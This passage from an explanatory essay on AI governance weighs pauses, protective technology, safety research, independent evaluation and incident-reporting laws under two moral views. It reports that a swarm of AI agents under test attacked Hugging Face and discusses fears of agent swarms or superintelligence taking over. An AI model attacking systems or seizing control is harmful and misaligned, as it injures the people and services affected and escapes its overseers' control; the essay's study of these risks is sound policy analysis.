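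They also want restrictions to last until researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, which could take decades, though they admit that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory instead proposes a pause with no minimum length, which countries would agree in advance to begin if AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. This resembles Bostrom's rule of letting tests decide and makes a pointless early pause less likely, but the institutes might not recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues argue that countries must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

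### Would rivals agree?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. Events since then mostly support this assessment. President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed and has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The White House has, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

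Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, as Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities would prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't make the models safe inside the companies. A swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, and the attack helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown.

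A treaty that only careful countries observe does much more harm than one that nobody signs. An impersonal thinker who doubts that a pause would hold can still support work now that would make a pause easier to enforce, such as tracking chips and developing ways to verify how they are used. Scher and colleagues suggest roughly this approach, with transparency measures first and strict limits later. These early steps don't delay medical progress, so people who count only the living have little reason to oppose them.

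### Developing protection first

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace of progress. *Differential technological development* means advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, either by speeding up the protective ones or by slowing down the dangerous ones.

Suppose people will learn to make a new kind of pathogen in ten years and to defend against it in fifteen, and that each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The five-year gap carries a total risk of about 5%. Bringing the defence forward by three years reduces this to 2%. Halving the speed of all technology would stretch the gap to ten years and nearly double the risk, while doubling the speed of everything would halve the gap. So in this case, general acceleration is safer than a general slowdown, but working on the defence is better than either. (The numbers are ours.)

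Amodei hopes AI itself will help, because carefully built systems could be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while, and superintelligence could invent several new kinds of weapon at once.

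Early evidence from cybersecurity fits the idea that attackers will have a temporary advantage. Britain's cybersecurity agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the rise may come from people getting better at noticing AI, and the figures don't show who will be ahead in five years, but they suggest that defenders won't automatically keep up.

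Protective technology can also increase risk. Designing a vaccine may require research that would help someone make a weapon, and companies that build more powerful AI to defend against AI also bring superintelligence closer. Better vaccines and more secure software would also do little to stop a superintelligence that already had the power to take over.

Institutions may also need to come first. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider what would happen if superintelligence made it cheap and easy to build a device that could destroy humanity. Preventing this could require extreme international cooperation and surveillance. They suggest working on cooperation early, but also mention favouring paths that would leave one actor strong enough to stabilise the world. Such an actor could also set up a permanent tyranny, so this protection is much riskier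 than a vaccine.

### Paying for research and evaluation

Safety research appeals to both moral views, because faster safety progress can make a launch safer and earlier. It can also be cheap compared with what is at stake. Jones's estimates of how much self-interested people should spend reach several percent of GDP. The main American government body for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The ten-year programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed would spend up to about $1 billion a year on AI safety research, a hundred times the American body's funding.

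Spending more on safety research doesn't guarantee more safety. Research that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful and profitable, which may speed up development, and sharing safety techniques can encourage reckless developers to launch sooner. Safety research also helps only if developers use it, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that companies in a race may reject methods that delay a system or make it perform worse, however effective they are.

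AI companies hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research, which could make that research far faster. Scher and colleagues object that early AGI may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that a system capable of solving them would be more dangerous. People would also need to know that the system was trying to help, or be able to get useful work from it even if it wasn't. These are good reasons not to rely on the plan, but even partial success could be valuable.

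AISI wrote to the British government in November 2026 that today's safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The lack of evidence is a reason for more research, but it also makes it hard to say how much risk another billion dollars of research would remove.

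Independent evaluation gives people information about how dangerous a system is. Companies have commercial reasons to judge their own models safe, and outsiders can check their claims. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Amodei wants governments to make every leading company do something similar. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

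This improves on companies testing their own models in private, but the evaluators still depend on companies for access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic is ahead in the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Government evaluation isn't always open either. The White House has decided not to publish its framework for pre-release testing of new models (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The public can't judge how much a passing result means without knowing how officials test the model.

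Evaluation can do harm if people trust it too much. In Bostrom's model, a system that passed its first test still had a 24% chance of causing catastrophe. A company that took one pass as permission to launch could be more dangerous than one that ran no tests but remained cautious.

### Rules that do not set a date

Governments can also regulate AI without deciding when anyone may launch it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. It protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

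A framework can help by making a company decide, before it has a finished product and a reason to change its mind, which dangers would lead it to stop. Incident reports help other developers look for the same fault. This could matter a lot, since Amodei says companies across the industry, including Anthropic, have had less severe incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face. The reports would also give governments better evidence for deciding whether a pause is necessary.

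But a company can write a weak framework and follow it perfectly. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies put effort into paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce risk.

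Voluntary rules are weaker still. In September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that follow it will monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though it allows that governments might later turn its steps into law. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would go further, with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

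Britain wants an international version. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in November 2026 with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
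- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Countries may find these principles easier to accept than a limit on computing power, because none of them requires any country to fall behind. For the same reason, they might change very little. Agreement is also slow. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to the compact at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the summit. Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

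Rules without a date still leave open the moral question of how much danger should stop a launch. Suppose evaluators could establish that a system carried a 5% transition risk, and that another year of work would remove a tenth of it. Someone who counts only living people could reasonably let the launch go ahead, since their limit is about 6% at today's death rate. Someone who takes the impersonal view and puts background existential risk at 0.1% a year should insist on waiting until the transition risk fell to about 1%. The two could agree on every test and report and still disagree about what "unacceptable" means in a framework or a conditional treaty.

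### Where the moral view decides

The table compares the four policies on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives.

| Policy | Impersonal view | Person-affecting view | Where the view decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | Support it if it is likely enough to hold, even for decades. Oppose it if it would mainly stop careful developers or lead to tyranny. | Support a short pause if it is likely to hold and the risk is high. Oppose a long one unless it removes a very large danger or ordinary medicine keeps people alive. | How long to pause, and how much doubt about compliance to accept |
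| Protective technology first | Support it, and hold back dangerous technology even if its benefits arrive later. | Support it, but be less willing to hold back technology that would also save lives soon. | Whether to delay technologies that are both dangerous and medically useful |
| Safety research and independent evaluation | Support much more of both, and use the results to reach a very low risk. | Support more of both, partly because they can allow an earlier launch. | What to do once the risk is moderate |
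| Rules without a date | Support them if they change what developers do, and set a very low limit on acceptable risk. | Support them if they change what developers do, and allow a launch at a higher risk. | The level of risk at which the rules should block a launch |
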